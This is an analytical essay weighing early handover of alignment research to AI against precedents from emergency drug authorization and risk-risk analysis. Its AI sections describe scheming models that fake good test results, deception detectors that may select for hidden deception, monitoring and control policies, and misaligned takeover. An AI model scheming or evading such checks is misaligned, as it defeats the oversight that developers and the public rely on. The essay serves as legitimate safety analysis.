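# Emergency drug approval and risk-risk analysis as precedents for trusting AI with alignment research early

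## Early deference to AI and the precedents it is compared with

Emergency drug approval lets patients use a medicine or vaccine before its makers have finished testing it, because people die while the tests go on. Some AI safety researchers similarly propose that developers hand the work of making AI safe to AI systems before anyone can show that those systems have no hidden goals, because waiting for better evidence is also dangerous.

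The United States usually handles emergency drug approval through the emergency use authorization (EUA), which temporarily permits the use of an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency. The Food and Drug Administration grants an EUA on less evidence than full approval requires, and can revoke it.

Risk-risk analysis compares the risk that a measure reduces (the target risk) with the risks that it creates or increases (the countervailing risks). A regulator assessing a vaccine, for example, would weigh deaths from the disease against injuries from the vaccine.

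Few writers on AI have explicitly made the comparison with medicine. Advocates of handing research to AI argue from lead times, rival developers and the slowness of human checking, so most lessons from drug regulation have to be inferred from similarities between the two arguments. The two arguments differ in how well the harm from waiting is known. A drug agency that waits knows the disease and can count the deaths. AI researchers worry chiefly that if they wait, a less careful company will build a more powerful system first, an event that has never happened and whose harm nobody can count. The advocates also mention the people who die of age and illness in the meantime, but they give those deaths weight mainly in the unlikely case where almost all doubt about the AI has gone.

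### Alignment, scheming and deference

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Training shapes a system's behaviour but does not give developers a readable list of the goals behind it. An AI is scheming when it covertly pursues its own goals while behaving well to win trust. A competent schemer would pass a behavioural test, and if it can tell when it is being tested, it can act differently afterwards. Good results are therefore equally consistent with an honest system and a scheming one, which is the main reason nobody can yet establish that a system has no hidden goals.

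Deference means letting AI systems do and judge alignment research, including work on their own successors, without humans checking the results. Early deference begins before anyone has established that the systems have no hidden goals. Its advocates usually propose that the AI also make strategic decisions and guard against outside dangers such as rival projects and terrorist misuse.

The opposite policy is control, under which developers treat the AI as if it were scheming and set up monitoring and restrictions that would prevent it from doing great harm even if it were. A company might also choose a policy between the two, trusting AI systems with some research that it cannot check while keeping the strategic decisions for people. Or it might drift into deference without choosing it. A researcher who has to approve 10,000 research tasks a day, each of them four hours' work, can formally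 veto any of them but would not know if the AI systems were faking their safety results.

In late 2026 there was also a larger dispute over whether humanity should leave its whole future to AI. The blogger thezvi opposes this in *AI #197* and reports that many others do too, though many also expect strong pressure towards it. Deferring to AI on alignment research is a narrower proposal. In the version its advocates prefer, the AI stays open to human correction and people still make the long-run decisions about values.

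### The case for handing over early

The argument starts from a particular situation. A company with broadly good intentions leads its competitors by somewhere between one and twelve months. Its AI systems do well on tasks that people can check, and testing has turned up no gross misalignment. The company wants the lowest total risk:

total risk = risk of deferring + risk of waiting

The risk of deferring is the chance of a catastrophe caused by the AI that the company trusts. The risk of waiting is the chance of a catastrophe from other sources, such as a less careful developer, while the company withholds its trust. People who add the two risks together admit that this is a simplification. The company has to decide how much of its lead to use for training larger models, how to divide the rest between testing the models and putting them to work, and how closely humans should check that work.

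Advocates then compare the amount of work with the time available. If a rival is three months from a runaway loop in which its AI keeps improving its own software, and a safe response would take 25 to 125 years of ordinary research, the research must go 100 to 500 times faster than usual. AI systems might make this possible. In the advocates' illustration, AI systems think 50 times faster than people, a workforce of 100,000 instead of 1,000 speeds up the work another 10 to 20 times, and working around the clock triples the speed. The combined speedup is 1,500 to 3,000 times, well above what is needed. All of these numbers are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even with fairly large errors in them.

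Human checking would remove most of the speed-up from using AI for the research. To hold the chance of catastrophe to about 5 per cent even if its AI is a schemer, the company would need people to read the research, learn the new techniques and build up intuitions about them, which is nearly as hard as doing the research. Methods in which AI helps with the checking, such as a debate between two systems before a human judge, might allow a tenfold speed-up, but advocates doubt that they would allow a hundredfold one. So the company has to either stop checking most of the work or give up most of the speed-up.

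If no one checked its work, a scheming AI could train its successors as it pleased. A weaker AI is less able to deceive its examiners, so its test results are more reliable. Advocates also expect weaker systems to be less likely to have hidden goals. They conclude that the company should hand the research to the least capable AI that can do it well, roughly at the level of the best human experts, rather than train a stronger one and try to supervise it. Handing over early also leaves more of the company's lead for testing and research. If the company waits too long, its current systems can no longer finish in time, so it has to train larger ones, which uses up more of the lead and creates a need for even larger ones.

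The first AI only needs to be honest and sensible enough to make its successor more so, and the improvement can continue from one generation to the next. One tentative estimate among advocates puts the chance of success above 90 per cent given such a start and a lead of only a month or so, but it does not include the chance of getting that start. The company should keep preparing as long as another month of human work lowers the risk of deferring to the AI by more than the month's delay raises the risk of waiting.

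Two of these steps are weak. The first is the claim that scheming grows with capability. This may be false, because many hidden-goal problems seem to come from badly designed training tasks, and a larger model that learned from fewer examples could train on a small, carefully made set. The second is the assumption that an AI can be good enough for alignment research and still be weak. Some questions in that research have very little data. If progress on them takes the learning ability of a top human expert, an AI with that ability could study far more material than any person and might soon be far beyond human level in general. There would then be no safe period in which to hand over the research. Advocates guess that such learning ability is unnecessary, but they say they are not confident.

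### What the advocates concede

The fullest statement of the case for deferring to AI early mostly sets scheming aside. It assumes that other work has dealt with hidden goals and other reasons tests might mislead, and covers what else an AI would need before people could rely on it: good judgement, skill at research that is hard to check, and steadiness over very long projects. Yet by the same account, most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare would come from scheming. The argument therefore leaves out the largest part of the risk of deferring, and anyone who cites it as a reason to trust an AI that might be scheming has to address that risk separately.

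Advocates also say that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that they would much prefer more time. They think it is probably the best option for a company that cannot get more time, but they mostly don't defend that claim. They don't offer a method for estimating how likely deference is to go well, because they are very unsure how to do it. This matters because the rule is to defer whenever deferring looks better than the alternatives, with no minimum standard of safety. If time were short enough, some advocates would consider deferring to an AI they thought was probably scheming.

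The most detailed plan along these lines, a rough working draft, assumes a responsible leading company with the same lead of one to twelve months. The company would scale up to the weakest AI that could take over the research, pause there, spend most of its lead making that AI trustworthy, and then hand over the research. The planners call a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of their plan, and they expect real companies to act much less reasonably. They also list alternatives in which the company stops developing stronger models, lets its rivals overtake it and gives them its safety methods, or tries to copy human brains into software so that human minds can work at AI speed. They guess that copying brains would take three to five years even with an enormous effort.

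Simply adding the two risks also ignores the value of time, because it treats a catastrophe after one month as no worse than one after six. In those five months, a government might step in, the rival might have a setback, or the companies might reach an agreement. A company that has already handed control to a scheming AI loses all of those chances.

If AI companies decide when to hand alignment research over to their models, advocates of an early handover expect them to make the models too powerful and hand over too late, because a deliberate handover sounds more frightening than another, stronger model. A company might also hand over the research and then ignore an AI that advised it to slow down.

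### Training a system whose work nobody can grade

A sharper objection came in 2025, in response to a proposal that human researchers should aim to replace themselves with AI and leave the harder problems to it. The objection was that people cannot train an AI to give good alignment arguments if they cannot judge those arguments themselves. Machine learning works well where people can tell a good answer from a bad one, because their verdicts become the training signal, but experts disagree about which alignment arguments are good. Suppose a foundation with a mistaken forecast runs an essay contest to find its own errors, and the judges always give the prize to the most reassuring entry. An AI trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them rather than to find the truth, and a strong one would learn to exploit whatever flaws the judges had.

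The reply was that developers could proceed in small steps. They would first build an AI that faithfully imitates an excellent researcher doing three months of work. That AI would build and check one that can do six months of work, and so on up to decades. Each system would face tasks only slightly harder than those on which its predecessor had tested it, so a sudden change for the worse would be surprising unless the system had been faking. A slightly different version of the defence later proposed training and testing how an AI changes its mind. If it revises its views in response to evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do, and has no hidden goals, then it should get about as far through long reflection as they would.

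Some critics of the chain argued that many copies working for three months cannot always do what one mind does in six, because some thinking has to happen in sequence. They pointed out that an earlier attempt to divide hard reasoning among people who each had little time had gone badly. Others asked what a developer should do after catching the first system in a deceptive train of thought. Further training might remove the deception or might only teach the system to hide it, and the developer could not easily tell which. One suggestion was to use the detector only to accept or reject finished models, not in training, and to try a different training method after each rejection. That is probably better than training against the detector, but it still selects, more slowly, for models that the detector misses.

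By the end, the two sides agreed that the difficulty is making sure the first AI in the chain is not faking. The defender thought experiments could solve this, and the critics doubted it. The original objection also still has some force, because someone must judge whether an AI is reasoning well about questions on which the best human reasoners disagree.

### How much alignment research AI does in late 2026

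AI already does a good deal of alignment research of the kind where a score can show whether a method works. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery of the user and leaks of private information. Five copies of the model worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on small models and saw the scores. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the copies had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

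Anthropic reports that, on deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. But the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, whereas the 28 humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison. They also found that starting the AI researchers from a human idea did not improve their results.

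The study measured success with benchmarks, which matters for the dispute about grading because neither a human nor an AI had to judge whether an argument was sound. When the AI researchers worked towards a single benchmark, their gains did not carry over to other tests, so the results depended a good deal on the people who had assembled several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues contrast these faults with the errors an automated researcher might make on tasks that are hard to supervise, which people can miss when their own judgement is flawed.

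Cotton-Barratt (2026) draws a similar line in *Three types of automated alignment work*. He divides the work into experiments, conceptual work (including deciding what to aim for and how to measure it), and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. Experiments are the most obvious fit for current AI. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work and notes that it is often the hardest part of empirical research as people now practise it. Early deference would hand over the conceptual work as well, and the August results offer little evidence about that.

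Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figures come from an index that the company published in September 2026. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Deference would belong at a higher level of the scale, full autonomy with no human in the loop, which Claude has not reached in any area the company measured. The index covers all AI development and gives no separate figure for alignment research. Safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research and development in a sample week in July.

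Humans already review only a small fraction of the AI activity flagged by monitoring at Anthropic. In August, around 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time. Raj reports that an automated monitor screens every action before it takes effect, and that the monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a human. The monitoring looks for misconduct, which is a different task from judging whether research is correct.

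In early November, thezvi's *AI #193* quoted a warning from Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

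## Comparing the risk of acting with the risk of waiting

A measure against one danger can create another. When regulators ban a pesticide, for example, farmers may turn to a replacement that is no safer. Whipple's *Redistributing Risk* (1985) reported this worry about the pesticide EDB, whose main alternatives had been studied less. Whipple thought that many safety measures, perhaps most, worked without conspicuously shifting risk, but he admitted that nobody knew how common the exceptions were.

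Ten years later, Graham and Wiener's book *Risk vs. Risk* turned the worry into a method. For each countervailing risk, an analyst asks whether it is the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The two answers together give four types of tradeoff. Rascoff and Revesz criticised the method in their 2002 article *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, but the article includes examples of all four types.

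| Type | Kind of harm | People affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | After a ban on cyclamates, sweeteners linked to cancer, consumers turned to saccharin, which researchers also linked to cancer |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | The flame retardant Tris protected children in pyjamas from fire but raised their risk of some cancers |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Recycling lead batteries moves the risk of lead poisoning to smelter workers and their neighbours |
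| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Fuel-economy rules reduce pollution but put some drivers and passengers in less safe cars |

The types can overlap in practice. Drivers breathe polluted air too, so the fuel-economy example is partly a substitution.

The analyst then has to weigh the risks against each other, considering how likely and how severe each harm is, how many people it could reach, who would bear it, when it would happen and how certain the estimates are. No formula sets the weight of each factor, so two analysts with the same figures can disagree about, for example, whether a child's death should count for more than an adult's.

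*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) compares the side effects of regulation to iatrogenic injuries, which are injuries caused by medical care. Wiener rejects both the principle "do no harm", which would rule out most treatments, and ignoring side effects. He argues that regulators should aim for the largest reduction in risk after subtracting the risk they add. Searching for side effects also takes time and money, so they should keep down the combined burden of the search and the harms it misses.

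With a given technology and budget, regulators can usually reduce one risk only by increasing the other. A "risk-superior" move reduces both, usually because someone has invented a better technique.

### Airbags, asbestos and fuel economy

Early airbags inflated with enough force to kill a small person. According to official 1997 figures that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Driver-side airbags therefore saved about 79 lives for each one they took, and passenger-side airbags saved about five. The driver-side deaths were a risk offset, because the airbags protected and killed people in the same group. On the passenger side, adults got much of the protection while children died, which is closer to a risk transfer.

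Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag that killed fewer children and saved more adults would be risk-superior. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency, let carmakers fit weaker airbags from 1997, and in 2000 it ordered them to phase in smart airbags, which protect small occupants by inflating gently or not at all.

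In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), an industry group challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rule against asbestos. A federal appeals court struck down the rule, partly because the agency had not considered how toxic the likely substitutes were, although they too could cause cancer. The court said this failure "deprives its order of a reasonable basis". Wiener also raises, without vouching for it, the possibility that a ban would have caused more road deaths, because asbestos was an ideal lining for car brakes. The EPA did not issue another ban on chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States, until 2024, when its use had already fallen steeply.

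In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. NHTSA* (1992), a free-market think tank challenged a fuel-economy standard of 27.5 miles per gallon. It argued that the standard raised the price of large cars, so people would keep their old cars or buy small ones, both of which were less safe. Judge Stephen Williams agreed that NHTSA had not properly addressed this argument, and noted that the agency itself accepted that small cars were less safe. Judge Abner Mikva dissented. He did not object to comparing the risks, but he thought the agency had already considered the argument and reasonably rejected it. The court sent the decision back to NHTSA, which kept the standard and explained it more fully. The court accepted that explanation in 1995.

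In both cases, the judges required the agency to examine which risk was greater rather than deciding that themselves. In 1999, a court similarly ordered the EPA to study whether ground-level ozone, which damages the lungs, also protects people from skin cancer and cataracts by blocking ultraviolet light. Two years later, the EPA concluded that any lost protection was negligible compared with the benefits of cleaner air, though some economists complained that it had not taken the evidence seriously enough.

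### Deaths from the cost of a rule

A rule can also harm people by making them poorer. Richer people tend to live longer, so Ralph Keeney, Kip Viscusi, Randall Lutter, John Morrall and others have tried to count the deaths that follow from the cost of regulation. Their method, health-health analysis, uses a simple formula:

net lives saved = deaths prevented − (cost of the rule ÷ cost per induced death)

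An induced death is one that happens because people have less money to spend on food, housing, health care and safety. Rascoff and Revesz report Keeney's estimate that every $7.25 million of regulatory cost in 1980 dollars ($14.7 million in 1999 dollars) may induce one death. Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi put the figure at about $15 million in 1999.

Suppose a rule costs $300 million and prevents 30 deaths. If every $15 million in costs induces one death, the rule induces 20 deaths and saves 10 lives on balance. In 2001 an economist at General Motors urged the EPA to use $7 million, which is close to Keeney's figure before the correction for inflation. At $7 million, the same rule induces about 43 deaths, more than it prevents. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the rule with either figure, because the EPA then valued a life at about $6 million, which makes the 30 lives worth $180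 million.

Critics also doubt that the cost per death measures anything real. Sick people earn less, so poor health explains part of the link between wealth and health, and an attempt to separate the two effects was inconclusive. Keeney's model assumes that lower income causes deaths without explaining how. A temporary loss of income also affects health differently from a permanent one. The effect also depends on who pays. A $6 million bill would probably do nothing to Bill Gates's health but could harm many poor households. If the cost would fall on the poor, the government could shift it to others instead of weakening the rule. By the same logic, a rule that creates jobs should save lives, for instance among unemployed people hired to clean up toxic waste.

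In March 1992 the White House budget office used health-health analysis to justify suspending its review of a rule on more than 600 air contaminants in workplaces. It argued that the rule might harm workers' health by putting them out of work. Senator Edward Kennedy called this "Alice in Wonderland economics". Congressional investigators found that the office had used the method to get around a legal ban on cost-benefit analysis and had made technical mistakes. The office backed down. The method still had some supporters, and in 2001 Justice Stephen Breyer used a form of the argument in a Supreme Court opinion, writing that pre-industrial society was "not a very healthy society".

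Wiener would keep health-health analysis, which concerns deaths from the cost of a rule, separate from the study of countervailing risks, which are the rule's side effects. Countervailing risks are like the injuries a hospital treatment can cause even if it is free and available to every patient. Deaths from the cost of a rule are like the harm from a shortage, when treating one patient may mean not treating another. Rascoff and Revesz see less of a difference, because in both cases a health measure leads to harm through some chain of events.

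### Side benefits

Rascoff and Revesz object that users of risk-risk analysis look for side harms and overlook side benefits. Medicine has many examples of both. Thalidomide caused birth defects and left the world's markets in 1961, but the American drug regulator approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to reduce air pollution, but they also prevented poisonings. Accidental deaths from the gas fell by half between about 1970 and 1987, although growth in the population and number of cars should have doubled them. According to one model, a tax of $25 per ton on carbon emissions would also bring $13 to $14 of benefits from cleaner air for each ton of carbon cut.

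They trace the bias to the method's history. It became prominent during two waves of hostility to regulation, after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and after the Republican victory in Congress in 1994. Agencies tend to overlook both harmful and beneficial side effects, but the White House reviewers and courts that check their work hear mostly about the harmful ones.

In their book, Graham and Wiener had offered the defence that organised groups press regulators to move risks onto people who take no part in the discussion, while no comparable pressure produces accidental benefits. They added that a regulator who foresaw such a benefit would try to get something in return from the people who stood to gain, or would scale back the measure to avoid giving the benefit away.

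Rascoff and Revesz reply that this could explain only transfers and transformations, where the new risk falls on different people. Most regulatory decisions also have organised groups on both sides. A group that wants a rule has good reason to look for one with side benefits, because the people who gain may become allies. Regulators have little reason to spend time removing side benefits, and often could not. For example, limits on sulphur dioxide from power stations also reduce greenhouse gases, and it is hard to see how a regulator could separate the two effects.

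The method's supporters have also defended its politics. Viscusi argued that limits on regulation are acceptable if they stop rules that don't serve society's interest. Wiener pointed out that liberals worry about the side effects of dams, police chases and long prison sentences much as conservatives worry about those of environmental rules. These are good reasons to look for side harms, but not to ignore side benefits. In 2003 the White House office that reviews regulation, then headed by Graham, told agencies to consider both. Wiener (2020) describes a similar change in risk management more broadly, from considering single impacts to considering multiple ones.

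### Early deference as a risk tradeoff

Risk-risk analysis was developed with cars, chemicals and medicines in mind, so applying it to AI takes some interpretation. If the measure is to defer to AI early, the target risk is that of waiting and the countervailing risk is that of deferring. The type of tradeoff depends on which outside danger the company hopes to prevent.

If the danger of waiting is that a careless rival will build an AI that takes over, early deference is a risk offset, because both harms are AI takeovers and both fall on everyone. If the danger is that terrorists will use AI to make a weapon, early deference is a risk substitution, because the harms differ but everyone is exposed to both. If the danger is that people will die of age and illness before AI can produce cures, it is mostly a risk transformation, because the old and the sick have the most to gain while everyone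 bears the new risk.

Advocates of early deference simply add the two risks together. This is most defensible for an offset, where the outcomes are nearly the same and the company can compare their probabilities. In a substitution or a transformation, the outcomes differ, so the company also has to decide, for example, how many deaths from disease it would need to prevent to justify a given chance of losing control to an AI. The advocates mostly avoid this problem by concentrating on the risk from careless rivals.

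A fair comparison also needs a realistic baseline. Workers who remove asbestos risk injury, but they would face some risk in other jobs too, and Wiener points out that only the difference should count against the clean-up. Similarly, only the risk that early deference adds should count against it. If the company would otherwise train a stronger AI and supervise it badly, much of the danger from its own AI would exist anyway. If it would otherwise keep a weak AI under tight control, early deference adds nearly all of that danger.

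Deference could also raise the target risk itself. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of *Risk vs. Risk*, Esty mentions that fuel-efficient cars are cheaper to run, so their owners drive more and use up some of the fuel they save. Similarly, a rival that learned of the leader's handover might cut its own testing to keep up. The company itself might also become less careful about its other precautions if it had thousands of AI systems working on safety, much as Viscusi argued that child-resistant caps lull parents into leaving medicines within reach. Rascoff and Revesz find the evidence for this lulling effect unconvincing, because the caps could just as well remind parents that medicines are dangerous.

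Their complaint about missing benefits applies here too, since adding two risks leaves out the side benefits of each choice. Counting those benefits for only one choice would bias the comparison towards it. If a developer trusts an AI early and it is honest, it might find safety methods that other developers could use and give the public sound advice about slowing down. Waiting gives researchers time to improve their tests and governments time to negotiate.

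Advocates of early deference want outside researchers to build training tasks and benchmarks that improve AI's conceptual reasoning, meaning its judgement on vague or philosophical questions where answers are hard to check. If this worked, it would be risk-superior, because a company could then hand over its research to a smaller model, which would be less able to scheme, and keep more of its lead for testing. The advocates expect companies to neglect this kind of reasoning because improving AI's skill at programming and AI research brings benefits sooner.

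But the idea depends on companies reacting as the advocates hope. A company that trained its models until a fixed date, regardless of their capabilities, would get a better reasoner of the same size, and some of the improvement would probably make it better at scheming. If the company never stopped having humans check the work, those checks would still slow the research, so the main effect might be more danger from the AI. Better strategic reasoning could also help a company's leaders or a government seize power illegitimately. An agreement among developers to slow down might lower both risks with fewer of these problems, but only if they could reach one and keep to it.

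### Estimates that rest on judgement

In the airbag case, regulators could count the lives saved and lost, and medicine has similar records. Wiener describes a Harvard study of more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State. Reviewers found that medical care caused an injury in 3.7 per cent of hospital stays and that 14 per cent of those injuries were fatal. They had to separate the effects of treatment from those of illness, and considered only 5 per cent of these judgements close calls.

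Nobody has such records for either risk of early deference, because neither kind of catastrophe has happened. Researchers can study AI systems that cheat on tests or companies that cut corners, but they need judgement to estimate the chance of a takeover from this evidence. The record may stay hard to interpret even after a handover, since a scheming AI can also do good work.

In the health-health example, roughly halving one doubtful number changed the rule's estimated net effect from saving lives to causing deaths. With early deference, both risks are uncertain, probably by much more than a factor of two. If careful people can defend a tenfold range for either risk, a company cannot decide what to do by adding the risks together unless one range lies well above the other.

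The two estimates can also rise or fall together. If AI progress is faster than the company expected, a rival may be closer to a dangerous system, which raises the risk of waiting. But the company's own AI may also be better at deceiving its examiners, which raises the risk of deferring to it. News of rapid progress is therefore weaker evidence for a handover than the risk of waiting alone would suggest.

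A company that wants to go ahead could choose estimates that suit it, much as the budget office used health-health analysis in 1992 to get around the law. Esty considers the same worry about environmental policy and concludes that open analysis is harder to distort than a decision made without analysis. People compare risks whether or not they write the comparison down. Critics can attack a written estimate, which is a good reason for a company to publish its estimates, although publishing them doesn't make them accurate.

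### Losing the later chances of rescue

A handover to a scheming AI would end later chances of rescue, such as a treaty, and a small model shows how much this matters. In the model, deferring to the AI today ends in catastrophe with probability p, or q if the company first tests the AI for another month. During that month, an outside catastrophe happens with probability h and a rescue with probability r. For simplicity, the model assumes that a rescue removes both dangers and that an honest AI would deal with the outside danger once the company deferred to it.

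Deferring today carries a total risk of p. If the company waits for a month and then defers unless one of the two events has happened, the total risk is:

h + (1 − h − r) × q

Waiting is better when this is less than p, which means:

h × (1 − q) < (p − q) + r × q

The left side is roughly the danger that the delay adds. On the right, p − q is the benefit of another month's testing. The advocates' rule for when to stop preparing compares these two terms but omits the last one, r × q, which is the chance that a rescue arrives and spares the company a handover that would have ended in catastrophe.

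If r is 5 per cent, this term adds half a percentage point to the case for waiting when q is 10 per cent, and three points when q is 60 per cent. So the lost chances of rescue make a large difference only when the AI is probably untrustworthy. The omission matters most for advocates who would defer even to a probable schemer if time were short. Even with this term, the model understates the case for waiting, because the company has to defer after a month even if waiting another month would be better.

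### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distrusted demands for proof of safety in advance. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that people learn what is dangerous mostly by trying things, noticing what goes wrong and correcting it. If nobody may try anything without first proving it harmless, society loses that knowledge and remains exposed to dangers that the new thing would have removed. He thought precautions made sense against dangers people could predict, but he put more trust in resilience against surprises, meaning the ability to notice trouble and recover from it. He also argued that richer societies are safer, an idea that health-health analysis later quantified.

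Much of this fits ordinary technology well. Early airbags killed people, but officials could count the deaths and engineers could change the design. The usual objection to Wildavsky is that trial and error works only if people survive the error and can see it, and those killed in a nuclear war could not learn from it.

Small trials of AI researchers are possible. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, benchmarks showed within days whether an AI researcher's methods worked, and a bad method did little harm. Such trials reveal honest mistakes and poor skill, but a scheming AI could pass them, and its first visible failure could be a takeover that nobody can reverse. Wiener describes risk management as a series of decisions with learning in between, but here there may be nothing to learn from before the decision that matters.

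Waiting, like deferring to AI, is a trial that could end in an error nobody survives. A policy of never deferring without proof that the AI is trustworthy would be reckless if a rival were about to lose control of its own AI, and Wildavsky's point about the dangers of inaction fully applies in that case. But a company that waits a month loses part of its lead and can then reconsider, while one that hands its research to a scheming AI may not get to reconsider.

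## Deciding that there is an emergency and no adequate alternative

A company that could safely wait would have little reason to trust an AI early, so the case for early deference depends on the claims that time is short and that no safer option is adequate. Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*) requires American officials to reach similar conclusions before issuing an emergency use authorization (EUA).

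### The steps before an authorization

The process usually starts when a cabinet secretary determines that there is an emergency. The Secretary of Homeland Security can determine that the country faces a heightened risk of attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, and the Secretary of Defense can determine that American forces face such a risk. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can determine that there is a public health emergency affecting national security or Americans living abroad. In all three cases a "significant potential" for an emergency is enough, so officials can act before anyone falls ill. Homeland Security can also start the process by identifying a particular agent as a material threat.

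The health secretary then decides whether to declare that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations for a type of product, such as diagnostic tests. After the defence secretary makes a determination, the health secretary has 45 days to decide and must then act promptly. In a recent example from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026), the defence secretary's determination about threats to American forces took effect on 15 July 2026, and the health secretary's declaration followed on 31 August.

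A declaration does not release any product. The head of the FDA decides about each one, after consulting other health officials where that is feasible. As the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) explains, the agency must reach four conclusions:

- The agent named in the declaration can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
- The product "may be effective" against the disease, which is a lower standard than full approval requires.
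- The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The sponsor, the company or public body that requests the authorization, supplies much of the evidence. It can start sending data before any declaration, and the FDA encourages this because some emergencies leave only hours to act. The agency can also issue an EUA in advance, for example while an outbreak is still confined to another country.

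HHS must publish each determination and declaration, and the FDA must publish each authorization with its reasons. Outsiders can therefore see who found an emergency and on what grounds, but they can do little to challenge the finding in court. Section 564 commits these decisions to "agency discretion", which leaves judges much less room to review them than they had in the asbestos and fuel-economy cases.

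### What counts as an alternative

Under the FDA's guidance, an approved product does not count as an alternative if it is unavailable or inadequate. A product is unavailable if there is not enough to meet the whole need. It is inadequate if, for example, the people at risk are allergic to it, if it comes only as a tablet and they cannot swallow, or if the germ may be resistant to it.

Only approved products count as alternatives. The FDA authorized the COVID-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. The Pfizer vaccine did not prevent Moderna's authorization because it had only an EUA. In an emergency, several unapproved products can therefore be on the market at once, and the FDA does not have to choose the best of them.

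The FDA compares a medical product with other medical products, so it can authorize a vaccine even if measures such as closing schools or wearing masks in public haven't failed. Other officials consider whether the country could manage without a vaccine, and their answer may affect how they see the emergency.

The meaning of "available" became important in August 2021, when the FDA gave full approval to the Pfizer vaccine for people aged 16 and over. The FDA still kept the EUA in force for this age group, partly because there was not yet enough of the approved version for everyone in it. The two versions had the same formulation, and the FDA said that doctors could use them interchangeably. Members of the armed forces who objected to compulsory vaccination argued over the distinction in court, because the law gives them more protection against having to take an unapproved product.

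### Emergency authorizations from anthrax to COVID-19

Congress created the EUA in 2004, in a law about defences against terrorism. The first one came out of a dispute over the anthrax vaccine, which the Defense Department had required troops to take since 1998. In October 2004 a federal judge stopped the compulsory programme because the FDA had not properly established that the vaccine's licence covered inhaled anthrax. About six weeks later the department determined that there was a significant potential for a military emergency involving anthrax. The health secretary made a declaration in January 2005, and the FDA issued the EUA the same month.

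The FDA had approved antibiotics for people already exposed to anthrax, but it had approved no other product to protect troops before exposure, so the vaccine could meet the no-alternative test. Under the EUA, troops could refuse it. By the time the authorization lapsed in January 2006, the FDA had issued a new order that covered inhaled anthrax. No one attacked American forces with anthrax. The department that determined there was an emergency also wanted the vaccine, and it acted after losing in court. The main safeguard was that the health secretary and the FDA each had to agree.

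During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the test often depended on whether approved drugs were adequate for a particular group. Tamiflu was approved for older children and adults, and the FDA authorized it for babies under one. In October 2009, the FDA authorized peramivir, an unapproved intravenous drug, for hospital patients who could not take the approved drugs or had not improved on them. The pandemic vaccine did not need an EUA because the FDA could license it as a strain change to existing flu vaccines. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* archive lists other authorizations for Ebola, Zika and the respiratory disease MERS, among others.

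Under the 2004 law a declaration lapsed after a year unless the health secretary renewed it. Congress removed that limit in 2013, and declarations now generally last until the secretary ends them. In April 2013 the health secretary made a determination about a strain of bird flu. Eleven years later, HHS's *Declaration of Emergency Pursuant to the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (2024) widened that determination to cover influenza A viruses that cause, or could cause, a pandemic.

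For COVID-19, the health secretary made a determination on 4 February 2020 and based four declarations on it over the next two months. The better-known "public health emergency" was a separate legal measure that HHS had to keep renewing, and it ended on 11 May 2023. Two months before that, Health Secretary Xavier Becerra had amended the determination to rest on a possible future emergency rather than a present one. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), the authorizations would remain in effect until there was no longer a "significant potential" for a COVID-19 emergency, unless the products gained approval first.

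On 29 June 2026 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. determined that the circumstances no longer justified emergency use. The three declarations for tests, respirators and other devices end on 26 December 2026, after 180 days' notice. The one for drugs and biological products ends on 29 June 2027, after a year's notice, and will have lasted more than seven years. According to the trade magazine *Respiratory Therapy*, the department explained that approved products are now widely available and that the notice gives manufacturers and hospitals time to adjust. Kennedy said the decision would reinforce confidence that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted".

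Politics can affect the end of an emergency as well as its beginning. In an August press release, HHS listed the terminations among the administration's achievements, under a heading that began "Ending COVID Insanity".

### The swine flu programme of 1976

The United States acted on a forecast emergency long before the EUA existed. In February 1976, a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. His virus came from pigs and resembled the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 675,000 Americans. Blood tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it, and thirteen had been seriously ill, including the one who died.

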